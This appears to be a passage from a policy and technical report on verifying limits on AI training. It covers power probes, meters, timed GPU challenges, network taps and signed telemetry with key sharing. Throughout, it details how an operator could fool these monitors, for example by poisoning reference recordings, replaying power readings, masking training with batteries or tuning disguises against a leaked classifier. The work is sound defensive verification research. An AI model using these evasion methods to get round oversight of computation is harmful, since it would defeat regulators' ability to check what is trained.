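Kimpson also tried the two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp published. The one trained on disguises caught every run in which training and inference shared the GPU, but it labelled all of the declared prompt reading as training. The one trained without disguises wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the prompt reading, but it completely missed a run in which the two programs shared the GPU without pausing. The 97% accuracy therefore didn't carry over reliably to new recordings, even on the same type of GPU.

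### Corrupting the reference recording

Kimpson's method depends on recordings made on the operator's own GPU, so an operator could try to train while the verifier is making them. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training, or 90 seconds, to the 340 windows that set the threshold, training made up 5% of the recordings. Because the threshold is their 95th percentile, it rose into the range of scores that training produces. The monitor no longer detected any of the run in which training and inference shared the GPU without pausing. Its alarms on declared work did not increase, so the verifier would have had no reason to suspect a fault.

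An innocent mistake can have the same effect. In another test, the model learned only from text generation, but the recordings used to set the threshold also included idle time. The model scored idle time as unusual, which raised the threshold, so the monitor missed all 188 training episodes. When both sets of recordings lacked idle time, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time on the test day, which a verifier would notice at once.

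A verifier can test the monitor by running known training on the GPU and checking for an alarm. This would expose the innocent mistake, because the faulty monitor flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training, but not the 18 windows Kimpson added, because the monitor still flagged more than 99% with them. The test therefore needs to include training that looks as much like the declared work as possible.

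The verifier also needs to watch the reference recordings being made. Kimpson compares this problem to the verification of nuclear warheads, where inspectors need to know that their reference warhead is real. The recordings need to be spread over several days, because a model that Kimpson fitted to a few minutes of text generation from one day flagged 29% of the text generation recorded on other days.

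### What these probes can't say about watts

Neither study could check the average power that NVML reports. A Rogowski coil responds to changes in current:

coil voltage ∝ change in current / time taken

A steady 600 watts and a steady 150 watts would both produce no signal. The probes' range started at 34 cycles a second, so they also missed slow changes. They didn't measure voltage, which is needed to calculate power, or the current the GPU draws through its motherboard slot. Both studies used only features that don't depend on the size of the signal. The studies are evidence that an outside instrument can recognise a workload, but they don't show whether a host is reporting the correct wattage.

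A power meter that measures both voltage and current, including steady current, can check the power draw that a host reports. Yang, Adámek and Armour used such meters to test NVIDIA's onboard sensors, but only on single cards whose owners cooperated.

### An illustrative cross-check

Suppose an operator's 10,000 GPUs report a total of 4 megawatts, or 400 watts each, and the verifier has a meter on their power supply that is accurate to 2%. These figures are assumptions. The meter's margin of error is then:

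2% × 4 MW = 80 kW

80 kW / 700 W ≈ 114 GPUs

The operator could run about 114 unlisted GPUs at 700 watts each without the meter reading clearly conflicting with the report. At the training speed assumed earlier, these GPUs could perform about 1.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in a year, roughly a seventh of the European Union's 10<sup>25</sup> threshold.

The operator can hide more training on GPUs that are on the list, because only the unreported part of their power shows up as a discrepancy. A GPU that draws 700 watts and reports 400 leaves 300 watts unexplained, so 80 kilowatts would be enough for about 267 such GPUs. If the operator replays readings from busy inference at 650 watts, each GPU leaves only 50 watts unexplained, and 80 kilowatts would be enough for 1,600. A replay whose average power exactly matched the real draw would leave no discrepancy for the meter to detect. The meter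 can limit how far an operator understates its power use, but it can't show what the power was used for.

Errors in NVML's readings matter less in this comparison than for a single GPU, because differences between individual sensors should largely cancel out over 10,000 GPUs.

Other equipment on the same supply is a bigger problem. Kocher and colleagues tested a four-GPU server and found that the power not accounted for by the main components' readings varied by 158 watts. If 2,500 such servers all varied by that much together, the total would change by 395 kilowatts, about five times the meter's margin of error. The verifier would therefore need to meter the GPUs separately from the fans and other parts, or measure those parts' power use accurately.

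### How much computation a power reading can hide

Even a perfect power reading isn't enough to determine how much a GPU computed, because the energy needed for an operation depends on the number format, the data and the clock speed. Multiplying zeros, for example, uses less energy than multiplying varied numbers because fewer transistors switch. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden computation this uncertainty allows.

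They assume that the meter is trustworthy and that the declared work really ran. The energy used over a period is then:

E = r<sub>dec</sub> C<sub>dec</sub> + r<sub>cov</sub> C<sub>cov</sub> + E<sub>0</sub>

C<sub>dec</sub> and C<sub>cov</sub> are the numbers of declared and hidden operations, r<sub>dec</sub> and r<sub>cov</sub> are the energy each kind needs per operation, and E<sub>0</sub> is all other energy use, such as idle power. An operator can choose data that makes the declared work use little energy, while the verifier has to allow for the possibility that it used a lot. The operator can use the difference for hidden work, as long as the GPU has time for it.

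Suppose the declared work uses a fraction *h* of the GPU's capacity. The hidden work, as a fraction of that same capacity, can then be no larger than:

β(h) = min[(h(r<sub>high</sub> − r<sub>low</sub>) + u) / r<sub>cov</sub>, (1 − h)γ]

The first limit comes from energy and the second from time. A declared operation might use anywhere from r<sub>low</sub> to r<sub>high</sub> of energy, *u* is the uncertainty in the idle power per operation at full speed, and γ is how much faster the hidden number format runs than the declared one.

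On an A100, declared operations on 16-bit numbers cost between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules each, depending mostly on the data. Hidden operations on 8-bit numbers cost as little as 0.51 picojoules and can run twice as fast. The uncertainty in idle power was 41.2 watts, which adds about 0.13 picojoules per operation. The worst case for the verifier comes when the declared work uses 42% of the GPU:

energy limit = (0.42 × 1.09 + 0.13) / 0.51 ≈ 1.16

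time limit = (1 − 0.42) × 2 = 1.16

The power reading therefore can't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the most the GPU could have done in the declared format. This figure can exceed 1 because the hidden operations use a faster format.

The calculation assumes that every unknown takes the value most favorable to the operator, which may be impossible in practice. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also built a working example with two runs that used the same total energy. The first performed declared operations on data that needed a lot of energy. The second performed the same number of declared operations on data that needed less, and used the saved energy for hidden work worth 0.41 of the GPU's capacity. For this setup, the true limit on hidden work is between 0.41 and 1.16.

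The upper limit falls to 0.34 if the verifier repeats the declared work on its own hardware at the same clock speed. It falls to 0.071 if the hidden work must also resemble one of two parts of a language model that Kimpson and colleagues tested. Also assuming that the GPU wasn't in its lowest-power idle state lowers it to 0.059.

To achieve the lower figures, a verifier would need a trustworthy way to learn the clock speed, and Kimpson and colleagues say that nobody can yet deploy one. Without it, repeating the work leaves the limit at about 1. The restriction to two tested workloads assumes that the operator will run only those, which a meter cannot enforce.

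Kimpson and colleagues also took their energy readings from the A100's NVML counter, which they treated as a trustworthy laboratory instrument. A meter outside the GPU would raise the limits, because it would have its own errors and would include losses in the power supply and cooling. The researchers don't extend the calculation to several GPUs, because an operator could choose how to spread the declared work among them.

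### Training's rhythm in a data center's power

Total energy use does not show when power rises and falls, and that timing can help identify training. When many GPUs train one model together, they all compute for a while and then exchange results, and their power falls during the exchange. This cycle repeats roughly once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a verifier could detect the cycle with one meter outside the operator's control, instead of a probe on each GPU.

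The rhythm drifts as some GPUs slow down, so looking for a single fixed frequency works poorly. Instead, they divided each five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second sections and searched for a frequency that stood out in every section and changed only gradually:

score = average prominence of the frequency − penalty for jumps between sections

In simulations, this method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms on 1% of recordings of permitted work. This required a meter that took at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With a one-second average, the default for power readings on many NVIDIA GPUs, detection dropped to 32%, because averaging over a whole cycle removes most of the rise and fall in power.

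Kimpson and colleagues tested eight disguises, including random pauses and a gradually changing rhythm. Only one, which greatly varied how much data the GPUs processed before each update, hid training in most five-minute recordings. Its most effective form hid training in 73% of them. Over a full day, the detection method still caught 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per day. Nearly all of the rest would have gone undetected even with longer monitoring.

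This disguise makes each unit of training less useful, though it doesn't slow the GPUs down. In a small experiment with a 30-million-parameter model, the most effective form needed 93% more computation to reach the same result. That figure might be different for a frontier model.

These tests used a simulated data center. The training part of the simulation draws on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference part themselves and didn't check it against real recordings. A single real A100 was a poor substitute, because it had no other GPUs to exchange results with and its power barely changed over each cycle.

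Some permitted work is also rhythmic. Inference on large batches of stored requests can repeat a similar cycle, and an A100's power controller produced a slow rhythm in their measurements. The method would also detect any small-scale training the operator is allowed to do, and it can't tell how large a run is.

An operator could also hide the rhythm with a battery that supplies extra power while the GPUs compute and recharges while they exchange results. This wouldn't slow training, although the equipment would cost money and wear out. Data centers might install such batteries for the innocent purpose of smoothing out power swings that can strain the electricity grid. The verifier could put the meter between the battery and the GPUs, or meter the battery itself.

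### Timed challenges

A verifier can also test a GPU over a network by sending it a task that a busy GPU would finish late. Software-only attestation similarly requires a device to calculate a checksum so quickly that altered code would cause a noticeable delay. In 2023 Ivanov and colleagues published SAGE, an early version for GPUs, which aims to verify that a GPU is running the right code without special security hardware. Monfared and colleagues use timing to estimate how busy a GPU is, even when the verifier trusts neither the host nor the GPU's firmware.

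Each of their challenges contains a nonce, so the operator can't prepare the answer in advance. The verifier checks both the answer and how long it took. They tried four kinds of task:

- Proof of work: the GPU tries different inputs until the hash of one falls below a target. This requires many parallel calculations and a lot of memory traffic.
- Delay function: the GPU repeatedly squares a large number, keeping only the remainder after division by another large number. Each step needs the result of the last, so extra processors can't speed up a single chain. The GPU works on many chains at once.
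- Matrix multiplication: the GPU multiplies large matrices until a result has a hash below a target. This uses the tensor cores, the parts of the chip that do most of the arithmetic in AI training and inference.
- Memory test: the GPU keeps a large block of random data in its memory and, at an unpredictable time, has to calculate a hash that depends on scattered parts of it.

The verifier can check each answer with far less work than the GPU needs to produce it, except in the memory test, where it needs the same data. For the matrix test, it doesn't have to repeat the multiplication. If the GPU claims that A × B = C, the verifier picks a random list of numbers *r* and checks whether:

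A(Br) = Cr

A wrong answer passes one such check at most half the time, so it passes five at most 1 time in 32. For the 32,768-by-32,768 matrices that Monfared and colleagues used, five checks take roughly 1/2,000 as much arithmetic as the multiplication.

The proof-of-work test needs more repetitions than the delay function because the time a GPU takes to find a solution depends partly on luck. The typical variation is as large as the average time, and averaging 100 answers reduces it to about 10% of the average time. The delay function takes almost the same time on every attempt.

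### What the challenges showed

Monfared and colleagues ran the first two tests on a T4, a small GPU from 2018, and the other two on an H100. In the proof-of-work test, a language model occupying 2 gigabytes of memory slowed the answers slightly, and one occupying 9 gigabytes slowed them more. On the H100, larger models also caused longer delays in the matrix test. The delay function responded mainly to work on the GPU's general-purpose cores.

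The memory test gave the clearest result. Monfared and colleagues filled 60 gigabytes of the H100's memory with test data. If the data was in the host's memory instead, the GPU had to fetch it over a much slower connection, which delayed the answer by more than 350 milliseconds. When they also ran a model with 72 billion parameters, the GPU's memory could not hold both, so part of the test data moved to the host, which was detectable from the late answers.

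A correct and prompt answer is good evidence that some hardware did the required work in the time available. It doesn't rely on a counter, a stored key or trustworthy firmware, but it doesn't identify the GPU that answered. Monfared and colleagues propose using small rounding differences to recognise the GPU model, and they accept that another GPU of the same model could reply. An operator could therefore keep a few spare GPUs to answer challenges. The verifier could make this harder by challenging every GPU at the same moment, because each would then need its own spare.

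Slow answers show that a GPU is busy, but not whether it is training. Inference caused the delays in these experiments. An operator could also pause training whenever one of the first three challenges arrived, and answer on time. More frequent challenges would increase the training time lost to these pauses, but they would also take more time away from permitted work.

Pausing is less useful against the memory test, because the data has to be in the GPU's memory before the challenge arrives. But the test takes up memory that an honest operator may need. A standard H100 has 80 gigabytes, so a 60-gigabyte test leaves 20 for permitted work, and it would not detect a training job that fits in those 20 gigabytes. The memory test had little effect on power or speed, whereas the other three tests used the GPU continuously and noticeably slowed a language model running beside them.

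Monfared and colleagues present these tests as ways of estimating activity, not as proof of compliance. They didn't set pass marks or measure how often the tests would wrongly flag an honest operator or miss a dishonest one. The memory test's 350-millisecond gap shows that the two conditions compared are easy to tell apart, but a dishonest operator would try to create conditions between them.

### Network taps

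A network tap copies or records the traffic on a cable. The amount and timing of the traffic between machines could help a verifier recognise training even if encryption hid the contents. Like an interlock, a tap could also show which machines were working together.

In their datacentre study, Kimpson and colleagues mention taps only briefly, among methods that require trust in the operator's hardware or staff. A verifier could install its own taps, but it would still need to know that they covered every relevant cable. Taps between servers would miss traffic between GPUs inside one server. Taps on unencrypted traffic could also expose training data or parts of the model, so a tap might have to record only the size and timing of messages.

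### Comparing the methods

The table compares the methods by what a verifier would need to use them and how far researchers have tested them.

| Method | What the verifier must trust | Access needed | What it could reveal | Scale tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current probe with a training classifier | The probe, its position and the classifier | Each GPU's power supply | Type of work, and possibly model details at high sampling rates | One H200, 17 models |
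| Current probe with a model of declared work | The probe, its position and the reference recordings | Each GPU's power supply, and supervised recordings | Declared workloads and any departure from them | One H200, one small model |
| Comparison of total power | The meter, and figures for other equipment | Power supply of the site or its GPUs | Total power use over time | Worked example only |
| Limit on hidden computation | The meter, and evidence that the declared work ran | Power supply, and ideally the declared program and data | Energy use, and the program if the verifier reruns it | Single A100s, read through NVML |
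| Search for training's rhythm | The meter, and no hidden battery behind it | Power supply of a site or group of racks | Timing of large jobs | Simulated data center |
| Timed challenges | That the challenged GPU answers for itself | Network connection and time on the GPU | How busy the GPU is | Single T4 and H100 GPUs |
| Network tap | The tap, and a complete list of cables | Network cables | Communication patterns, or contents if unencrypted | Not tested in these studies |

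None of the experiments on real hardware measured a group of GPUs training a model together. This matters most for the current probes, because each one monitored a single GPU and a site with 10,000 GPUs might need 10,000 probes. A verifier could install probes on a random sample of GPUs to save money, but the operator would see which GPUs had them and could train on the others. To prevent this, the verifier would have to move the probes without warning or hide which ones were recording.

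A meter on the whole site's supply avoids that problem and covers GPUs that the operator left off its list, as long as they don't have another source of power. It can't show which GPU caused a discrepancy. A verifier could use the site meter to detect missing power or a training rhythm, then take probes to individual racks to find the source. An operator who knew inspectors were coming could stop training before they arrived, so the verifier would need to keep the site meter's recordings and compare them with what the GPUs did during the inspection.

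## Who holds the keys and who can check the record

A meter on a data center's power supply may belong to the verifier, but it is on the operator's site, so each side can suspect the other of tampering with the readings. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem during the Cold War, when they considered checking a nuclear test ban with sensors on each other's territory. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at the US nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia National Laboratories, spent years working out how two parties who expect each other to cheat could trust the same data.

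### Seismometers on the other side's soil

Seismometers can record underground nuclear explosions. *Novel Applications of Cryptography in Digital Communications* (Omura, 1990) describes an arrangement in which two countries each install their own seismometers in the other. The country where an instrument stands is the host, and the country that relies on it is the monitor.

The host could test a weapon and send a false record of quiet ground. The monitor could invent a record of an explosion and accuse the host of breaking the treaty. The host might also suspect the instrument of sending military secrets to the monitor, so it would want to read every message. Encrypting the data with a key that only the monitor held would stop the host from forging records, but the host couldn't see what was leaving its territory.

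The sensor can instead leave the data readable and attach a code that shows where the data came from. Suppose the sensor and the monitor share a secret key *k*, and the sensor attaches to each record the kind of tag that protects the link between a GPU and its driver. The host doesn't know *k*, so it can't compute a valid tag for a false record, and the monitor can trust what it receives. The trouble starts when the monitor takes a record of an explosion to the United Nations. The host replies that the monitor wrote the record itself. An arbiter who is given *k* can check the tag, but the answer doesn't help:

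P(valid tag | the sensor made the record) = P(valid tag | the monitor made the record) = 1

*A New Family of Authentication Protocols*, by Anderson, Bergadano and colleagues, says that shared secrets make "mutual recrimination" possible. It also describes how the SWIFT banking network, which began in the 1970s, worked around the problem. Pairs of banks shared keys, but several independently run facilities logged every message, and these logs could be used to settle disputes. This arrangement costs money and requires a third party that both sides trust.

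A digital signature lets people check a record without being able to sign one themselves. In Omura's account of Simmons's design, a tamper-proof module inside the seismometer signs each block of data with a private key. Both countries, and perhaps a United Nations site, receive the data and can check the signature with the public key, but the host can't forge it. An arbiter can also rule out forgery by the monitor, provided that the monitor kept no copy of the private key when it built the module, and the host must trust the monitor on that.

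Simmons discovered that a signature can also carry secret information, which he called a subliminal channel. In many schemes the signer picks a random number each time, so one record has many valid signatures. A device could keep trying random numbers until the last eight bits of the signature matched one byte of a secret, which would take about 256 attempts. If a GPU signed one record a minute, it could leak 1,440 bytes a day, which is far too little for a model's weights but plenty for an encryption key. A scheme that allows only one valid signature per record removes this channel.

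### Two keys on one record

American engineers had an answer to the question of who builds the module before Simmons published his. According to Anderson and colleagues, the US company TRW designed a system for the National Security Agency in the 1970s to authenticate messages from sensors in missile silos, as a check on the SALT II arms treaty. A Russian device would encrypt each message, and an American device would then encrypt the result:

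ciphertext = E<sub>US</sub>(E<sub>USSR</sub>(message))

Each country trusted the device it had built. Neither could forge a message alone, because it lacked the other's key. Once everyone had logged the ciphertext, the countries would release the keys to each other and to outside monitors such as the United Nations, so that all of them could read the message. The keys had to be released after the logging because anyone who holds both can forge convincing messages. The designers preferred this to public-key signatures because neither superpower would have trusted a signing device made by the other.

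Simmons described a more general solution in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (Proceedings of the IEEE, 1988). The solution chains together two or more private authentication channels, so that each participant "need only trust the part of the whole which he contributed". None of the data ever has to be secret, and the parties can forge a record undetected only if they all cooperate. A party caught cheating can't escape by casting doubt on its own channel, because the other channels still authenticate the record.

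| Arrangement | Who could forge a record | Can an arbiter settle a dispute? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor and monitor share a secret key | Monitor | Only with an independent log |
| Sensor alone holds a private key | Whoever built the sensor, if they kept a copy | Yes, if the arbiter believes that no copy exists |
| Host and monitor each contribute a key | Only all the parties together | Yes |

Simmons called this a complete technical solution after nearly two decades of work. But he assumed that a working data acquisition system already existed and that cheating could occur only in the data it produced. A host that set its seismometer on rubber padding, or an operator that swapped a GPU's shunt resistor, would defeat the scheme without compromising a key.

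### What inspectors do with an anomaly

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, can't assume its sensors are perfect. It leaves cameras and radiation detectors running in nuclear plants between inspections. The cameras sign their images, and seals on the housings show whether anyone has opened them. A broken seal or a missing hour of video doesn't prove that material is gone, so the agency asks for an explanation, and inspectors may measure the material again.

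North Korea's case shows how far such an inquiry can go. In 1992 the agency's samples suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The agency asked for an explanation and, in February 1993, for access to two sites thought to hold nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and in April the agency's board reported it to the UN Security Council. The samples didn't establish how much plutonium was missing, but they were enough to justify asking for access to the sites, which an honest state could have granted.

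Ansari argues that hardware for governing AI should meet this standard, under which tampering leaves evidence, rather than be designed to make tampering impossible. The verifier then needs a way to act on that evidence. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets a member state demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state. The inspected state has no right to refuse, though no state has yet used the procedure. The convention also lets inspectors interview a facility's staff. A regulator with similar powers could treat 500 GPUs that are not reporting as a reason to visit the site that week. Without those powers, it would have no way to explain the gap in reporting.

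The network of stations that monitors for nuclear tests combines physical security with checks on the data. Sandia's *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes stations whose equipment sits in a locked vault, cabinet or building with an intrusion switch. Analysts also look for sudden changes in a station's background noise and compare its signals with those from the rest of the network. An earthquake reaches stations in many countries, so a host that faked one station's record would have to explain why it didn't match the others.

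GPU telemetry has no close equivalent to a second seismic station. Sensors in other countries can't detect a training run, and the neighbouring GPUs that could contradict a false record usually belong to the same operator. The closest substitute is an instrument the operator doesn't control, such as a grid company's meter.

Monitoring warheads is also difficult because the data may contain secrets that the host can legitimately keep. Benz, Tolk and Tanner (2014) describe a device called the Red Box, which checks that the data came from authentic monitoring equipment and then signs them. The host reviews the signed data before forwarding them to the monitor, and can withhold a record but not change it. An AI developer could likewise review signed GPU records before they left the site, provided the rules limited how long it could hold them and treated a refusal to send one as an anomaly.

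### NVIDIA as the party everyone trusts

In the seismic designs, each government could contribute a device it had built. With GPUs, a company that is neither the operator nor the verifier makes the sensor, the firmware and the signing key. If NVIDIA's chips signed their readings, the record would depend on the company's existing control over all three.

| What NVIDIA controls | How someone could misuse it |
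|---|---|
| Root certificate key | Certifying a key that no GPU contains, and so inventing a chip |
| Firmware signing key | Approving firmware that misreports power |
| Reference values | Listing the hash of that firmware as genuine |
| Revocation service | Making an honest operator's records fail the check |

There is still a good case for relying on the company. It already runs the certificate chain, the reference values and the revocation service, and a regulator would struggle to build replacements quickly. Neither the operator nor the regulator has its keys, so neither could forge a record alone. A proven forgery would also hurt the company's business, because it sells security features to banks and governments. Because so few companies make advanced AI chips, a rule that binds one or two of them covers most of the hardware. Ansari warns that this concentration may not last. The controls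 that treaties need most would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread widely, which is about as long as the concentration may last.

NVIDIA also has a financial interest in the outcome, because the operators whose records it would vouch for are its largest customers and a rule that limited training could reduce its sales. A vendor without that interest would still have to obey the law of the country where it is based. In 2016 a US court ordered Apple to write and sign software that would weaken the passcode protection on a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the government dropped the case after finding another way into the phone, so the case did not settle whether a court could force a vendor to sign such software.

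From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to governments around the world, and rigged some of the machines so that the agencies could read the messages. There is no public evidence that anyone has done this to NVIDIA's attestation system, but a Chinese negotiator wouldn't need evidence to object to a treaty whose records all depended on an American company's key. An American negotiator would object just as strongly to records from Huawei's AI chips, because Huawei would answer to the government under inspection.

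How much this matters depends on who uses the record. A US regulator checking a US laboratory can subpoena NVIDIA, send auditors and prosecute fraud, so relying on the company's keys takes little more trust than it already places in domestic firms. Between rival states, a record that one company can forge does not meet Simmons's requirement that forgery should need everyone's cooperation.

### Sharing the keys

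The simplest change would be to require a second signature on each record:

accept the record only if Verify(vendor's key, h, s<sub>1</sub>) = valid and Verify(second party's key, h, s<sub>2</sub>) = valid

A small module next to the GPU, made by the other side or by an international body, could add the second signature. NVIDIA could then not invent a chip on its own, because no module would sign for it. However, the module would sign whatever number NVIDIA's firmware passed to it, true or false. To check the number itself, the module would need its own current sensor.

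The parties could also share control of the firmware, with GPUs that accept a new version only after several of them have signed it. This protects against a secret order to one company, but it gives every signer a veto over security fixes. Suppose five parties must sign, and each has a 95% chance of doing so within a week:

P(all five sign) = 0.95<sup>5</sup> ≈ 77%

P(at least four sign) = 0.95<sup>5</sup> + 5 × 0.95<sup>4</sup> × 0.05 ≈ 98%

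Accepting four signatures out of five would remove nearly all the delays, but four parties could then approve dishonest firmware without the fifth. Two rival governments, each with two allies, might reasonably refuse any rule that lets the other side supply enough signatures by itself.

Open firmware is another approach. If NVIDIA published the source code and the exact tools for compiling it, each government could build the firmware itself, hash the result and compare the hash with the one in a GPU's attestation report. The two would match only if the GPU was running the published code. Ansari notes that Petrie and colleagues recommend open designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra for the root of trust in their guarantee processor. NVIDIA helped to start the Caliptra project but still keeps its GPU firmware closed. Publication would help both auditors and attackers find flaws. It also can't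 show that a factory built the chip according to the published design, which matters because the boot ROM that reports the firmware's hash is part of that chip.

A less demanding partial measure is a public log of firmware. NVIDIA would publish the hash of every version it signed, in a list that nobody could edit afterwards, but could keep the code itself secret. A verifier would reject any GPU whose firmware wasn't on the list. A special version for one customer or one intelligence agency would either appear in the log, where anyone could ask about it, or fail the check. The log wouldn't reveal whether the standard firmware contained code that falsified telemetry.

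Independent auditors could look for that line without publishing the code. They could also watch the company create its keys, and buy GPUs anonymously to check their readings against an external meter. But an audit only covers the company as it was on the day of the visit, and firmware changes several times a year. As a model for permanent auditors at AI companies, Scher cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The same approach would make sense at a chip vendor if a treaty came to rely on its keys. The choice of auditors would still be political, since a Chinese government is unlikely to accept an all-American team.

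For a domestic scheme, NVIDIA's signature, a firmware log and regular audits would probably be enough. A treaty would need at least a second key and a second sensor, which would make the monitoring system similar to verifier-owned instruments that don't depend on the GPU.

### Should the operator know the classifier?

Whoever holds the keys can write the record, but there is a separate dispute over who may know how the verifier judges it. Rahman and Tajdari treat an operator knowing the classifier's internals as "a disaster scenario for governance", comparable to a developer infiltrating the agency and stealing its software. Their main results therefore assume that the classifier stays secret.

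A 2026 argument against this view is that a state that might be accused of illegal training under a treaty will want to examine the classifier first, in case it is biased or has a back door. The operator would then receive, under the treaty, everything Rahman and Tajdari imagine it stealing. By this argument, their hardest test is the normal case, and the results to plan around are the detection rates for operators with inside knowledge, which are about 43% for disguised LoRA and 88% for training the whole model.

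Even at a 43% rate, the classifier would flag roughly 1,230 of the 2,880 half-minute windows in a day, compared with about 88 for a GPU doing permitted work, so the two would be easy to tell apart. But 43% is an average over particular attacks, and an operator who had tested disguises against a copy of the classifier would use only those it almost always misses.

The proposal is to publish the algorithm and the measurements it uses, and keep only the schedule and random selections secret. Cryptographers have followed a similar rule since the nineteenth century, designing ciphers to stay secure even when the enemy knows everything except the key. A leaked key is easy to replace, but a classifier that depends on secrecy may take months to redesign.

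Keeping the schedule secret works well for methods that take samples. If the verifier moves current probes among GPUs, sends timed challenges or picks boards to inspect, an operator who knows the method but not the schedule has to comply everywhere. Secrecy helps much less with telemetry that every GPU sends every second, because there is no schedule to hide. The verifier could train many classifiers on different groups of features and secretly choose among them for each audit. The operator would then need a disguise that defeated nearly all of them. Nobody appears to have tested how much harder that is than defeating one.

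Secret selection also gives the verifier a chance to cheat. It could look at all the data, pick the windows that happened to be false alarms and claim that it had chosen them in advance. A commitment prevents this. Before the audit, the verifier publishes:

commitment = H(schedule, random number)

Afterwards it reveals the schedule and the random number, and the operator checks them against the hash. The random number stops the operator from guessing schedules until one matches the hash. Anderson and colleagues built their authentication protocol from the same step, publishing a hash first and revealing the hashed value later.

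A domestic regulator can keep more of its methods secret. The US tax authority doesn't publish the formula it uses to choose returns for audit, but taxpayers can still challenge the result because what they owe depends on the audit, not the formula. A regulator could use a GPU classifier the same way, with a flag leading to an inspection and never directly to a penalty. Even so, the regulator should expect the classifier to leak at some point and test whether it still works against operators who have a copy.

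Openness makes no difference to an operator who is willing to train more slowly. Disguising a training run slows it down, which deters a company racing its competitors, but a government or a group planning an attack might accept a run that takes three times as long.

### Publishing telemetry now

Signed readings, joint keys and tested instruments are all years away. Another 2026 proposal is for publicly funded computing centers to publish their existing, unsigned GPU telemetry with labels describing each job, starting with Switzerland's Alps supercomputer. Alps has more than 10,000 NVIDIA GH200s, and researchers used it to train Apertus, a language model with published weights and training data. Frontier laboratories are unlikely to share labels, and individual researchers have only a few GPUs.

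The model for this is Galmon, a volunteer project that tracks Europe's Galileo navigation satellites. Galileo failed for about a week in July 2019, and the official channels explained little. Within about two months, the Dutch programmer Bert Hubert and other volunteers had built a network of receivers that publicly reported the satellites' condition. They could do so because the satellites broadcast to everyone and the European Union had published the signal's format.

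The proposal's author concedes that the comparison is imperfect. GPU telemetry stays inside the building unless the operator releases it. Nobody was trying to deceive Galmon's volunteers, but an operator under a treaty might try to deceive those checking its data. Voluntary publication would cover only the organisations that nobody is worried about. It could also do harm if a laboratory offered its participation as a substitute for verification and governments accepted that.

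The published data would therefore be of very little use as evidence of compliance, but they could be quite useful for research. Rahman and Tajdari never recorded more than eight GPUs working together, and Kimpson and colleagues had to simulate their data center. With labelled records from thousands of connected GPUs, researchers could test whether either method works at that scale and measure how often ordinary scientific work sets off a false alarm. At the nine readings a second used earlier, 10,000 GPUs would produce about 31 GB a day, which a public archive could easily hold.

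The archive would also give a forger genuine recordings of permitted work to replay. This adds little risk, because an operator with GPUs can record its own, and a verifier could search the archive for exact copies. A more serious danger is that voluntary publication becomes an excuse. The archive's managers could reduce this danger by stating on every dataset that the readings are unsigned and that nobody has checked them independently.

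They could also meter a few racks separately and publish those measurements alongside the telemetry. This would be useful on the GH200 even if users were honest, because one of the chip's GPU power readings has included the CPU's power.
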